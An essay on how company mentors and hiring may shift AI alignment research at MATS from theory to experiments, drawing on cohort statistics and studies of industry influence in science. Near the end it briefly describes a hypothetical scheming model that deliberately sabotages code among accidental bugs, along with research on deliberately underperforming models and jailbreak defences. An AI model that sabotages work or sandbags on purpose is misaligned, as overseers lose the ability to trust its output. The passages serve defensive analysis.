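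Company mentors sometimes give fellows more time than the model suggests. Team Shard, led by Alex Cloud of Anthropic and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, spent about five of its twelve weeks in early 2026 exploring ideas, while most teams seemed to take two weeks at most. Even so, its fellows presented the past week's experiments every Thursday, and the mentors encouraged them to move faster. A failed experiment is easy to report at such a meeting, but a fellow who has spent the week thinking without reaching a conclusion may struggle to fill the hour.

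There may also be too few places for people who mainly want to think and write, whatever their job prospects. One MATS applicant, who had no doctorate and couldn't code, wanted a stream where they could think, write and be challenged until a thesis emerged. They had great difficulty finding a mentor who offered that, because most mentors seemed to want to test very specific hypotheses. Better-paid theory jobs wouldn't have helped this applicant, who needed a mentor first.

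MATS could separate the effect of job prospects from these other explanations by asking applicants what they would most like to study and whether they already have a job or university place for after the program. If job prospects matter, fellows who do should stick with slow or theoretical topics more often than fellows who still need a job but have the same interests, similar records and the same mentors.

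## What has happened to the share of theoretical and long-horizon work

If hiring pushes fellows toward experiments, theory's share of alignment research should have fallen. It has fallen at MATS, which started in 2021 with theory alone and where most fellows now run experiments on language models. But most of this change seems to have happened by the winter of 2023–24. Since then, theory has made up roughly 5 to 15% of the program, depending on what one counts, with no clear trend. Nobody appears to have counted long-horizon work.

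### Kidd's account

Ryan Kidd gave the most direct account in November 2025, in an exchange with Oliver Habryka under *AI safety undervalues founders*. He described "an increasing pivot" from theoretical to empirical mentors and research agendas. He thought that strong Connectors had become a smaller share of each cohort but that their number had probably grown.

Kidd has watched the program from the inside for years, so his account deserves some weight. But he gave no dates or figures. A smaller share of Connectors also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller share of theorists, since most Connectors can run experiments. In spring 2024, MATS had already called its winter 2023–24 cohort its most empirical yet. If the pivot continued, later cohorts should be even more empirical.

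### What MATS fellows work on

MATS had 63 fellows in the winter of 2023–24. Of these, 44% were in interpretability, 18% in evaluations and demonstrations, 17% in oversight and control, 8% (about five fellows) in agent foundations, and 3% in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets a specification. The remaining 10% are unaccounted for.

In the same cohort, 52% of the end-of-program talks featured interpretability, which differs from the result of counting people. In the previous cohort, some talks counted under several topics and some fellows' work did not appear at all, which may explain the gap here too.

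Empirical topics also displace one another quickly. In summer 2023, about a fifth of final projects were in mechanistic interpretability, a somewhat narrower category than interpretability as a whole. After interpretability reached 52% of talks, MATS decided to reduce its dominance, and a year later 23% of fellows worked on it. A change of a few percentage points in the share of theoretical work is hard to interpret next to swings this large.

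For winter 2024–25, MATS sorted fellows by their mentor's track and found 10 of 77 (13%) in "agency". Agency is a broader category than agent foundations, so the increase from 8% doesn't show that theory had grown. Agency mentors also took fewer fellows each than mentors in other technical tracks, so theory's share looks slightly larger when counted by mentors than by fellows. MATS also classified mentors as empirical or theoretical, but it published the result only as a chart without figures, and some mentors fitted neither category.

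MATS (2025) listed 71 posters for summer 2025, with short descriptions that show whether a poster's label fits its subject. Nine (13%) were listed under agency, and five of those (7% of all posters) were mainly mathematical or conceptual. Tom Ringstrom, for example, worked on letting agents plan by decision theories other than maximizing expected value, which is built into the usual methods of reinforcement learning. The other four were experiments on language models. One of them, supervised by Anthropic's Ethan Perez, found that groups of coding agents could produce solutions that were less ethical than a single agent's but had similar business value.

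The next cohort had 6 agency posters out of 54 (11%), according to MATS (2026). At least four of these, again 7% of all posters, were theoretical. One showed that an agent's successive selves can get stuck in a stable pattern of distrusting each other, and another derived lower bounds on what a system must know about the world to guarantee safety. The share of posters labeled agency fell slightly while the theoretical share stayed about the same, but with so few posters, a single project changes either share by almost two percentage points.

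MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) covers the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026. Of these, 687 (31%) selected the theory track, as did 36 of the 126 people who received offers (29%). Applicants could select several tracks, so these figures overstate the amount of theory. Of the 126, 107 had selected the empirical track, so at most 19 (15%) chose theory without it. At least 17 of the 36 chose both, and some of them may have joined a stream where the work is entirely experimental.

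The same figures suggest that there are fewer places for theorists than suitable applicants. Streams ranked 11% of applicants who chose theory and 9% of those who chose the empirical track, but only 48% of the ranked theory applicants got an offer, compared with 73% of the ranked empirical ones. MATS's table shows a higher pass rate for theory only at the ranking stage, although MATS describes the rate as higher at most stages.

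MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 37 streams under the empirical track and 6 under theory for winter 2027. Four appear under both, so there are 39 different streams across the two tracks. Six of these (15%) do some theory, and two (5%), those of ARC and Richard Ngo, are listed under theory but not empirical. Streams differ greatly in size, so these percentages may not match the shares of participants. MATS's description of the theory track for autumn 2026 covered eight streams, including Abram Demski's on agent foundations, which is not on the winter list. The drop from eight to six is weak evidence of a decline, because mentors skip cohorts for many reasons.

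| MATS cohort | What was counted | Category closest to theory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 fellows | Agent foundations | 8% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 fellows | Agency | 13% |
| Summer 2025 | 71 posters | Agency (theoretical by content) | 13% (7%) |
| Winter 2026 | 54 posters | Agency (theoretical by content) | 11% (at least 7%) |
| Summer 2026 | 126 offers | Selected theory (theory but not empirical) | 29% (at most 15%) |
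| Winter 2027 | 39 empirical or theory streams | Theory (theory but not empirical) | 15% (5%) |

Rows that use different categories or units can't be compared directly. To build a proper series, someone would need to sort the project descriptions from every cohort since 2021 by one rule, preferably without knowing who the mentors were.

### Counts of the whole field

MATS is only one program, and theorists may go elsewhere. The broadest recent catalogue is *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, by the research group Arb. It sorts a year of papers and blog posts by research agenda, listing about 770 outputs under some 70 agendas, not counting its separate lists for companies. Theory accounts for 65 outputs (8%), compared with 26% for interpretability and 24% for evaluations. Theory's share of agendas is higher, at 12%, because a theoretical agenda typically has fewer outputs.

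The boundaries are debatable here too, because the review puts game theory for systems of several AIs in a separate section, and including it would raise theory's share of outputs to 10%. A bigger problem is that the reviewers used only public information and admit that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems one can already write a paper about. Someone who spent the year looking for the right definition would not appear, so the true share of people doing theory could be well above 8%. The reviewers also spent only about two hours on each entry, and one year's figure can't show a trend.

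Estimates of the number of researchers on each agenda are too rough to show how the share of theoretical and long-horizon work has changed. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives a range of 2 to 20 full-time equivalents for weak-to-strong generalization, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones. If the other ranges are similarly wide, adding them up won't give a useful total for theory.

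The total also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. The review puts more than 500 full-time equivalents on what it calls iterative alignment, which includes the company teams that adjust models' behaviour after initial training. Another 2025 estimate, based on a list of organizations, puts the whole technical field at about 600, so the two almost certainly use different definitions. If there were 60 theorists, they would make up 10% of a field of 600, but only about 5% if 500 company staff had been left out and were added. The second estimate also assigns whole organizations to categories, so a theorist at an experimental organization counts as an experimenter.

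For frontier companies, the review lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI, but it groups them by company, not by method. Sorting them by method would show what the companies publish, though not what they do internally. The theoretical share would also need to be compared with the share elsewhere, such as at universities. If 5% of company papers were theoretical, that would be close to a university share of 6% but far below one of 30%.

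### Long-horizon work

MATS says that theoretical work typically takes longer than empirical work to produce results, so theory's share is a rough guide to how much slow work fellows do, but a poor guide to how much they work on systems that do not yet exist. In the summer 2025 cohort, for example, Emil Ryd studied whether weak supervisors can train a stronger model that is deliberately underperforming. The experiment used existing models but was meant to prepare for more capable ones. Ryd's mentor was Joe Benton of Anthropic, so company mentors do supervise long-horizon work of this kind.

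None of the sources above sorts work by horizon. The *Shallow Review* labels weak-to-strong generalization "engineering" and says that it targets the average case, but neither label indicates when anyone expects it to be useful. Sorting projects by horizon would require knowing how many years the researchers expect each one to take and whether the system they are worried about exists. Many projects on scheming or control are expected to take little time but concern systems that do not exist yet. Theory may well make up a small share of MATS projects while research aimed at future systems makes up a large one.

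### Share and number

The share of theorists can fall while their number rises. Suppose a program has 10 theorists among 30 fellows and later has 15 among 100. Their share falls from 33% to 15%, but their number rises by half. In general, the number of theorists falls only if their share shrinks by a larger factor than the field grows.

The technical side of the field roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 300 to 600 full-time equivalents, judging by two estimates made by somewhat different methods. Given that growth, the number of theorists would have fallen only if theory's share had dropped by more than about half. Nobody has a reliable figure for that share in 2022, so we can't tell whether it did.

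How much theory gets done depends mostly on the number of theorists, but their share of the field has more effect on who reviews papers, advises funders and picks mentors. If experimenters hold most seats on a selection committee, theorists may find it harder to win support even as their number grows. Kidd's remark about Connectors describes a group that has grown while its place in the program has shrunk.

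### How unequal hiring compounds

A modest difference in hiring can have a large effect if the people hired go on to recruit others like themselves. Let s be theorists' share of the fellows in a cohort, h_T the rate at which employers hire theorists, and h_E the rate for everyone else. Theorists' share of the new hires is then

s′ = s·h_T / [s·h_T + (1 − s)·h_E]

In a hypothetical cohort of 100 fellows, 20 are theorists, and employers hire 30% of the theorists and 60% of the others. These numbers are invented, since no program seems to publish hiring rates by type of research. Employers hire 6 theorists and 48 others, so theorists make up 11% of the hires. If the new hires become mentors and recruit the next cohort in the same proportions, 11% of that cohort will be theorists, and another round of hiring at the same rates will reduce their share to 6%.

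The first cohort has one theorist for every four other fellows. Because theorists are half as likely to get a job, each round halves that ratio, to one for every eight, then one for every sixteen, then one for every thirty-two. This happens even if employers and mentors become no more hostile to theory.

But the calculation assumes a closed system in which every mentor is a recent hire, mentors attract only fellows who do the same kind of work, nobody changes topic, and theorists who don't get jobs never mentor anyone. These assumptions make it too pessimistic about theory. Ngo and Demski mentor without an employer, MATS selects mentors partly for variety, and people arrive from mathematics departments that the field's hiring doesn't affect.

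Even a moderate supply of outsiders stops theory's share from collapsing. Suppose that half of each cohort reflects the previous round of hires and the other half comes from a pool that is always 20% theorists. Theory's share then falls to about 16% in the second cohort, instead of 11%, and to 14% in the third, before settling at just under 14%. MATS's figures since 2024 look more like this than like repeated halving, although they are too rough to rule out a slow decline.

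The calculation also leaves out fellows who change topic to get hired. If a quarter of the 20 theorists in the first cohort switched to experiments before applying for jobs, employers would hire 4.5 of the remaining 15 theorists and 51 of the 85 experimenters, so theorists would make up 8% of hires instead of 11%. An outside observer could not distinguish this from a larger gap in hiring rates.

### Other explanations for the shift

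Better models may have made experiments more attractive to all researchers, regardless of employer. In 2021, researchers had no widely available chatbot in which to study deception. The *Shallow Review* lists 17 outputs on emergent misalignment, the general malice that Owain Evans's team found in models trained to write insecure code. This surprising result came from outside the companies, and within a year it had attracted about a quarter as many outputs as the review's whole theory section. In 2023, MATS defended its emphasis on empirical work by arguing that projects that often "touch reality" tend to have the highest expected value.

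If better models are the main cause, independent mentors should have moved toward experiments as well. In the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, they largely had. About a third of the fellows had mentors at frontier companies (27% of the 85% whose mentors rated them more motivated by reducing AI risk, and 63% of the rest). Yet 79% of the cohort worked on interpretability, evaluations, or oversight and control. Even if all the company mentors' fellows did such work, the remainder would be about 47% of the cohort, or more than two thirds of the independent mentors' fellows.

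This estimate is rough because mentors rated only 56 of the 63 fellows and some interpretability research is mathematical. Still, direct supervision by company staff can't explain most of the experimental work in what was MATS's most empirical cohort to that point. The estimate doesn't show whether independent mentors chose their topics with the companies in mind.

In a career survey, fellows in that cohort were most interested in working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS explained that these companies had the leading teams on many of the fellows' topics. A reader replied that the causation probably ran both ways, since people also choose topics because they want to work at these companies. Neither gave evidence on which effect is larger, but the reader's point is hard to dismiss because the jobs pay so much better than most others in the field.

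Another possible cause is that people expect powerful AI sooner. Someone who expects it within five years has less reason to start a ten-year program in mathematics. In 2024 MATS also saw a growing belief in the field that the most useful alignment research would happen inside frontier companies, especially once AI could help with it. For people who believe this, a short forecast is a reason to seek a company job, so the two causes are hard to separate. But short forecasts should discourage slow experiments as much as slow theory. If theory has declined and slow experiments have not, forecasts are probably not the main reason. Checking this would require data on project horizons, which nobody has collected.

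Funders have directly influenced MATS. In 2023 MATS acknowledged that funders' preferences somewhat affected its choice of mentors, and that it was looking for other donors so it could support more speculative research. The size of the winter 2023–24 cohort also depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about the mentors, so a mentor whom funders disliked could reduce the number of places for other mentors' fellows. How independent this influence is from that of the companies depends on where funders get their views. If they rely on advice from company researchers, some of the companies' influence reaches MATS through them.

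Some theorists who changed their minds about what was worth doing went into governance or government rather than to companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the best-known home of agent foundations, had turned toward technical governance by 2024, which includes work on how to verify and enforce rules for AI. Peter Barnett, a former MATS fellow who had worked there on a more empirical kind of agent foundations, also moved to technical governance. Paul Christiano left ARC for the US government's AI Safety Institute. Moves like these reduce the amount of theory without adding to experimental work, and because the *Shallow Review* leaves out policy work, people who make them can be missing from its count.

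MATS may also have run out of the theorists who were waiting for a program like it. A commenter under *AI safety undervalues founders* suggested that the first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years and were waiting for something like an internship. Later, larger cohorts then had to recruit newcomers. The commenter was explaining why fellows seemed less absorbed in AI safety, but the same argument would apply to theory, which dominated the field when the early fellows discovered it. If this explanation is right, the share of theorists would have fallen even if no employer had hired anyone.

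Finally, a program can choose its mix of topics. ERA, another fellowship, planned in 2024 for two thirds of its fellows to work on governance and technical governance. MATS described itself in 2023 as mainly a program for alignment research on AI systems similar to existing ones. It turned away only about two prospective mentors for that summer, so a shortage of theorists who wanted to mentor probably mattered more than rejections did. MATS pointed out that it trained about 60 people at a time in a field of perhaps 500 technical researchers, and that backing too many mentors with one style of research could accidentally steer the whole field.

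These causes probably reinforce one another. Better models make experiments more productive, productive experiments attract funders and employers, and their money pays for more mentors who run experiments. If so, there may be no good way to say what percentage of the shift each cause produced. One can still ask how different the field would look if company researchers had not mentored anyone.

### Isolating the effect of company mentors

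Comparing fellows of company mentors with fellows of theorists would confuse the effect of the mentor's employer with the effect of the research method. Fellows who spend three months on experiments may grow to like them whether their mentor works at Anthropic or at a nonprofit. A useful study would therefore compare the fellows of three groups of mentors: company experimentalists, independent experimentalists, and independent theorists. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the employer, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the method.

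MATS already has a setting for comparing the two experimental groups. According to MATS, company and nonprofit researchers pitched projects to the same fellows in its summer 2026 megastream. When several fellows wanted the same project and were equally suited to it, MATS could have chosen between them at random. Some would then have had a company mentor and others a nonprofit one by chance. Two years later, MATS could ask what they were working on and what they would work on if money were no concern.

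Almost nobody who wants to do pure theory applies to that stream, so such a lottery would mostly show whether company mentors move experimenters from one kind of experiment to another, for example from problems of future systems to faults in current products. To learn whether they draw people away from theory, MATS would have to use the same method on applicants who select both tracks. At least 167 applicants did so in summer 2026, although probably only a few of them were good enough for both a company stream and a theory stream.

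MATS could also compare fellows who choose their own topics with other fellows. In summer 2023, about a quarter of fellows reported total creative control over their research direction, and another quarter picked a project from a list or had one assigned. If fellows with full control did theory about as often as the rest, mentors' project lists would be an unlikely cause of the shift. But mentors who give fellows this freedom may attract unusual people, so the comparison should account for what each fellow wanted to study when applying.

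To estimate the effect of company mentors on the whole field, researchers would need to compare programs over time. Suppose the share of theoretical work falls from 30% to 12% in a program that brings in many company mentors, and from 30% to 20% in a similar program without them. The 10-point fall in the second program would represent everything that affected both, such as better models and shorter AI timelines. The additional 8-point fall in the first would be the estimated effect of the mentors. That estimate would be wrong if the first program had invited them because its applicants were already losing interest in theory.

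Comparing the same mentor's projects before and after a change of employer avoids some of these problems. Evan Hubinger supervised Johannes Treutlein's theoretical work before joining Anthropic, and Nina Panickssery's experiments afterwards. This shift would be expected if the company had changed what he offered, but language models also improved a great deal between the two projects, which could also explain it. A convincing study would need dozens of mentors who changed employers and a matched group who did not during the same years.

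## What studies of industry ties in academic science show

Nobody has measured what alignment researchers would study if company mentors did not exist. Economists and sociologists have long studied what happens to researchers in other sciences who take company money, work near companies or move to them. Some of these studies measure topics, some measure openness (whether results end up in papers or in patents and secrets), and some follow careers. These outcomes need to be considered separately, because a large effect on patents does not show that anyone changed topic.

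### Companies and AI research

Most AI researchers in the United States work in industry. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publications to Census employment records for 42,000 of them and found that industry's share rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented the same growth in a 2023 *Science* article, which MIT IDE introduces in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. The share of new AI PhDs in North America who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with a company co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. By 2024, 90% of notable AI models came from industry, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

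Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson also worry about industry's influence on research topics. In AI the same models often serve both products and basic research, so companies that dominate applied work can also steer basic research. But their figures cover people, computing power and output, and don't show that research topics have changed.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured topics directly. They collected 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020, picked out those on AI, and used an algorithm to find 557 usable topics in the abstracts. One of their three measures of variety is the Rao-Stirling index:

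D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of topic i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, which is large when the two rarely appear in the same paper. If a group works on only two topics, a distance of 1 apart, and divides its work equally between them, D is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If 90% of its work goes to one topic, D falls to 0.18.

Samples of 1,000 papers involving a company were less varied on all three measures than samples of the same size with no company involved. Companies did relatively more work on language, computer vision and recommendation systems, and relatively less on symbolic methods, health and the ethics of AI. Variety in the field as a whole grew quickly after 2012 and then levelled off, starting around 2017 on two of the measures.

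The evidence is weaker for individual organizations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them over three years, adjusting for how much each one published. They ran nine versions of the comparison without giving each organization its own baseline. Companies' research was narrower in eight of these, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only two. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the narrowest organizations, along with Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error were wide. Prestige, or working on whatever is currently most successful, may therefore explain some of the apparent company effect. Companies may also have hired people whose interests were already narrow.

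Newer studies of citations and novelty have had mixed results. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of papers with company funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Company-funded papers also cited newer work and slightly more papers funded by other companies. The preference for newer work could come from short research horizons or from deep learning being a young field.

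Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia*, scored the novelty of 17,783 papers and 25,305 patents on language processing. A document counted as novel if it combined methods, tools, datasets and metrics that are far apart in meaning. Academic work was more novel than industry's, especially in patents. Working with a company made little difference to a paper's novelty, although Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research that found joint work more novel.

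*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), by Jurowetzki and colleagues, found that when researchers left universities for companies, their work tended to become less novel and less influential. The study covers 143,000 researchers and 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of this literature. The inventory also lists research showing that disruptive papers, which displace earlier work instead of building on it, fell from nearly 50% of all papers in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. Some of the researchers who moved might therefore have become less disruptive even if they had stayed at a university.

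Akcigit and colleagues use a better comparison group, academics who changed jobs but stayed in academia. Researchers who moved to industry published 65% fewer papers a year than this group and obtained 530% more patents. The percentage increase in patents is so large because few academics patent anything, and the chance of patenting rose by only 6 percentage points. These are effects on openness and don't show whether researchers changed topics, since a researcher could study the same questions at a company and publish less about them.

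Social media research is closer to alignment research in that companies support studies of harms connected with their own products. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) links 49% of published research in the area to industry. Industry ties were unusually common in work on how users share misinformation and sparse in work on how platforms behave. The study acknowledges that this doesn't prove that companies redirected any researchers. A similar pattern in alignment would be many projects on how models misbehave and few on how companies decide to release them. Comparing the number of theoretical and experimental projects would not reveal this pattern.

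### When a company moves in next door

Scientists who work with companies may have preferred applied research all along, so differences in their work may not come from the companies. Xia (2024), in *How Does Industry Shape Academic Science?*, largely avoids this problem by comparing university scientists in counties that a company chose for a large new plant with similar scientists in counties that narrowly lost, before and after the announcement. A firm planning such a plant usually considers dozens of locations, and a trade magazine reports the winner and the runners-up.

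Scientists in the winning counties went on to write 19.7% more papers relevant to the new plant, and 12.7% more papers that led to commercial use. They did not publish less overall, and citations to their papers rose by about 5%, so their topics shifted with no sign of a loss in quality. The shift was modest. If a quarter of a scientist's papers had been relevant to the company before, about 30% would be afterwards.

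Scientists changed direction immediately after the announcement, about two years before plants opened on average, and this timing is the finding that matters most for alignment. The change remained when Xia excluded everyone who had received money from the company or collaborated with it. Expansions of existing plants had no such effect, even though they also bring money and potential partners. Plants that didn't fund research or employ highly skilled people had no such effect either. Xia concludes that scientists were paying attention to what the company might offer them later.

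Fellows and students who choose experiments in the hope of a job offer would be doing much the same thing, even if they have never met a company mentor. If a study compares fellows of company mentors with fellows of independent mentors, and both groups hope to work for the same companies, the difference between them will understate the companies' influence.

An older survey also suggests that commercial influence reaches researchers without direct industry ties. *From matters of integrity to cultural transformation* cites Curry and Kenney's 1990 report that almost half of industry-funded researchers said commercial considerations affected their choice of projects. More than a quarter of faculty without business support said so too. The true shares could be higher, since researchers may not always notice or admit such influence.

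Direct ties probably matter as well. Sohn's *How Local Industry R&D Shapes Academic Research* examined agricultural companies that adopted genetic engineering in the 1980s. Universities within 50 miles of their research headquarters then produced about 28.5% more industry-relevant research than similar universities elsewhere. The effect was stronger for major cash crops, and joint papers with local companies seemed to be an important way the companies influenced research. Xia objects that the two groups of universities may have differed in ways Sohn could not observe, and that the result covers only one field.

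Both estimates cover whole groups of scientists near a company. A fellow who works full-time on a company mentor's project has a much closer tie, so the effect on that fellow could be far larger than 20 or 30%.

### When public money disappears

A loss of independent funding can also push researchers toward companies. US federal funding for a narrow field sometimes falls temporarily by 40% or more, for reasons that have little to do with any individual researcher. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) examines such cuts at 22 universities between 2001 and 2017, comparing researchers whose fields had a cut with researchers whose fields never did.

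The affected researchers published about 15% fewer papers, and the drop was mainly in basic research and highly cited work. Their chance of being named an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, though the extra patents tended to be lower quality. Private funding rose by 29% in fields that received any, but total funding still fell by 14%.

The researchers also had less money altogether, which could have reduced their basic research whoever paid for the rest, so this result doesn't prove that company money drives out basic research. Babina and colleagues think the source of the money mattered too, because a simple shortage would not lead people to patent more. They also found that when a private firm owned a patent, that firm had funded the research over 40% of the time, compared with 1.6% expected by chance. This is strong evidence that firms control the results of research they fund, but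 weaker evidence that they choose the topic.

In alignment, the nearest equivalent is a theorist whose philanthropic grant ends. Babina's results suggest that if such grants became scarce, researchers would do less theoretical work even if company mentors behaved exactly as before. The size of the effect would probably differ in alignment, because Babina and colleagues counted publications in PubMed, a biomedical database, and patents matter much more in biomedicine than in a fellowship whose usual product is a public paper.

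### Less theory, more exploration

The sociologist James Evans found that industry can draw scientists away from theory while making their work more varied. He compared the themes and methods of over 18,000 articles on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a plant that geneticists use as a model, with their funding sources. According to *Industry collaboration enhances academic science, sociologist finds* (2010), government-funded studies clustered around theoretical hubs, while industry-funded ones more often used new techniques or examined processes that nobody had investigated or unusual combinations of genes.

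His explanation is that other scientists award government grants and reward work within existing theories, while companies want discoveries and care little about the theory behind them. AcaWiki's *Industry collaboration and theory in academic science* summarizes a 2006 version of the research, which had strong evidence that industry made academics more exploratory and weaker evidence that government funding made them more inclined to confirm existing ideas. But companies may have picked scientists who already liked to explore.

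This seems to contradict Klinger and colleagues, who found that company research on AI was less varied. One possible explanation is that plant biology was concentrated in government-funded theory, so company money drew researchers into less crowded areas, whereas AI research is concentrated in deep learning, where the companies lead. If that is right, the same pull toward experiments would have made MATS more varied in its early days of pure theory, but would make it less varied now. Theory can therefore decline without a loss of variety, and variety can fall without a decline in theory.

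Working with a company can also help academics do more open science. *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions* (Bikard, Vakili and Teodoridis, 2019) examines 33 discoveries that two or three teams made at about the same time, where at least one academic team had a company partner and at least one did not. In later work on the same subject, the lead academics with company partners produced 50% more papers, weighted by citations, and fewer patents than those without. They had not been more productive before the discovery.

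Bikard and colleagues attribute the gain to a division of labour in which the company pursues the commercial side and leaves the academic free to pursue the science. The gain came mainly from discoveries with commercial as well as scientific potential, and from partnerships with established firms. The study starts from a shared discovery, so it can't show whether companies influence which topics academics choose. Fellows are less likely to benefit from this division of labour than established professors, who can take the more fundamental half of a joint project, because fellows usually join a project whose topic the mentor has already chosen.

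Company sponsorship without collaboration seems less favourable to openness. Bikard and colleagues cite a survey of 1,060 German academics by Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole. Company sponsorship, compared with other funding, raised the expected probability of a publication delay from 14% to 33%, and of a partial or complete ban on publishing from 11.2% to 35%.

### What doctoral advisers pass on

Doctoral advisers are the closest counterpart to mentors in ordinary science, but research on them covers students' success better than students' choice of topics. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) links early-career advisers to students who publish more, receive more citations and are more likely to get a faculty job. Students of mid- and late-career advisers tended to do more disruptive research and had an advantage in getting posts at top institutions. These are associations,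 and ambitious students may choose different advisers.

*Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) cites research linking an adviser's strong publication record to a better chance that students will pioneer topics of their own. Its own results suggest that computer scientists who keep working with their advisers have less academic success later. Continued collaboration may hold them back, or those who struggle to become independent may be more likely to continue. Fellows who join their mentor's team keep the kind of tie that the paper associates with a weaker academic career, though many of them don't want an academic career.

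*The Color of Money*, an earlier version of work by Babina, He and colleagues, found that researchers with a higher share of federal funding were less likely to join an established firm and more likely to stay in academia. Private funding had the opposite effect. The paper used changes in each field's federal funding to separate these effects from researchers' own preferences, so the result supports the idea that whoever pays for someone's research can influence where that person works next.

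Some professors have had a role much like a company mentor's. Fortune (2025) reports that before ChatGPT, many corporate AI labs let established academics keep part-time university posts, where they trained graduate students while also doing research for the company. Some professors think such arrangements have become less common. When Geoffrey Hinton moved from the University of Toronto to Google in 2013, two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, went with him. The move was part of a deal that included their startup, so it was not a typical path from student to employee. Comparing the students of professors who hold company posts with those of other professors in the same department would better show how often advisers lead students into industry.

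### How a fellowship differs from a doctorate

A five-year doctorate lasts fifteen times as long as a four-month fellowship, so a doctoral adviser has much more time to change what a student finds interesting. But a doctoral student can also spend a year on an idea that fails and still finish, which a fellow doesn't have time to do. Short programs probably have less influence on lasting tastes and more on the choice of the next project. Even brief contact may matter, though, since Xia found that scientists changed direction before the company had arrived.

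Fellows also differ from the scientists in the best natural experiments, who came into contact with a company without seeking it, for example because their county won a new plant. Many fellows want a company job before they apply and may already have changed topic to get one. The change during a fellowship could therefore be smaller than in Xia's study, even if the companies' total influence is larger.

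Career stage also complicates the comparison. Xia found that the effect was larger in the middle of a scientific career than at the start or end, but strongest among scientists who were new to the company's topics and had no commercial experience, as many fellows would be. The effect may be smaller for junior academics because someone else runs their lab, which gives them less freedom to change topic. In a fellowship, the person who decides the topic may be a company employee.

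The findings on secrecy and patents are the least relevant to fellows, most of whom work outside company systems and aim to publish. Company safety teams also publish much of their work, so a former fellow who joins one may see a much smaller fall in papers than the 65% that Akcigit and colleagues found for AI researchers in general. But if companies hire more experimenters than theorists, even a smaller fall in what those hires publish would cause public papers to understate how far the field has moved toward experiments.

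## Whether the shift toward work the companies value helps or harms alignment

If company mentors do draw newcomers toward experiments, that could be good for alignment, and Ryan Kidd of MATS thinks it mostly is. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on the hardest theoretical parts of alignment, thinks most current research isn't leading to a solution. Wei Dai thinks some safety work that looks useful may make a catastrophe more likely.

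### Kidd's case for experiments

Kidd gave his reasons in the comments under *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (2023), which he co-wrote. About a third of that summer's final projects were evaluations or demonstrations, and a fifth were in mechanistic interpretability. A reader saw signs of Goodharting (pursuing a measure of success until it no longer tracks success) and feared that MATS was favouring projects with quick feedback and visible results over speculative, neglected ones.

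Kidd answered that projects that frequently "touch reality" often do the most, in expectation, to reduce the risk of catastrophe. MATS supports speculative agendas mainly for their "exploration value", since one of them might change how the field thinks, and as a hedge. He pointed out that the summer program had also covered agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and a new way of steering language models through their internal activations. Nina Panickssery used that kind of steering in the paper she wrote before joining Anthropic, so a neglected agenda can also be experimental work that a company soon values.

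The disagreement was partly about how large the hedge should be. Evaluations, demonstrations and mechanistic interpretability made up just over half of the projects. When another commenter asked what shares would look healthier, the reader guessed half the actual figures or less, which would give the three areas a combined share of about a quarter at most. Neither side had a way to calculate the right figure.

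In his 2025 exchange with Oliver Habryka under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd described a race to lower the "alignment tax", the extra cost or lost performance of making a system safe. A company with strong competitors is more likely to adopt a safeguard that lowers performance by 1% than one that lowers it by 20%. Researchers who know how the company trains its models are probably best placed to reduce the tax.

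Another commenter there defended the unglamorous work of training models to behave better. Current models often write insecure code by accident, so nobody could tell if one did it on purpose. Suppose that in every 1,000 programs, a scheming model deliberately sabotages one and makes 100 others insecure by mistake. About 1% of its insecure programs are deliberate. If better training reduces the mistakes to one in 1,000, half of the insecure programs are deliberate, and each one deserves investigation. Developers could also use more sensitive monitors without getting too many false alarms.

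This commenter thought it more than 50% likely that such work, done well, is enough to get AI systems that are more competent than people and aligned enough to do the research on aligning their successors. If so, people can leave many of the theorists' problems to those systems. The main drawback, according to the commenter, is that companies would look more competent and less reckless than they are, and the world would miss some warning signs.

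### When a company uses a fellow's result

One Anthropic fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Given a handful of example attacks, the method blocks the whole class they belong to. Anthropic says it became a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, which the company uses for models that could substantially help someone make, for example, biological weapons.

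The fellow had an Anthropic mentor and so was already talking to people who could try the idea, while an outsider would have had to persuade the company to try it. Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks the method has stopped, so the example is evidence that a company used the work, but not of how much risk it removed.

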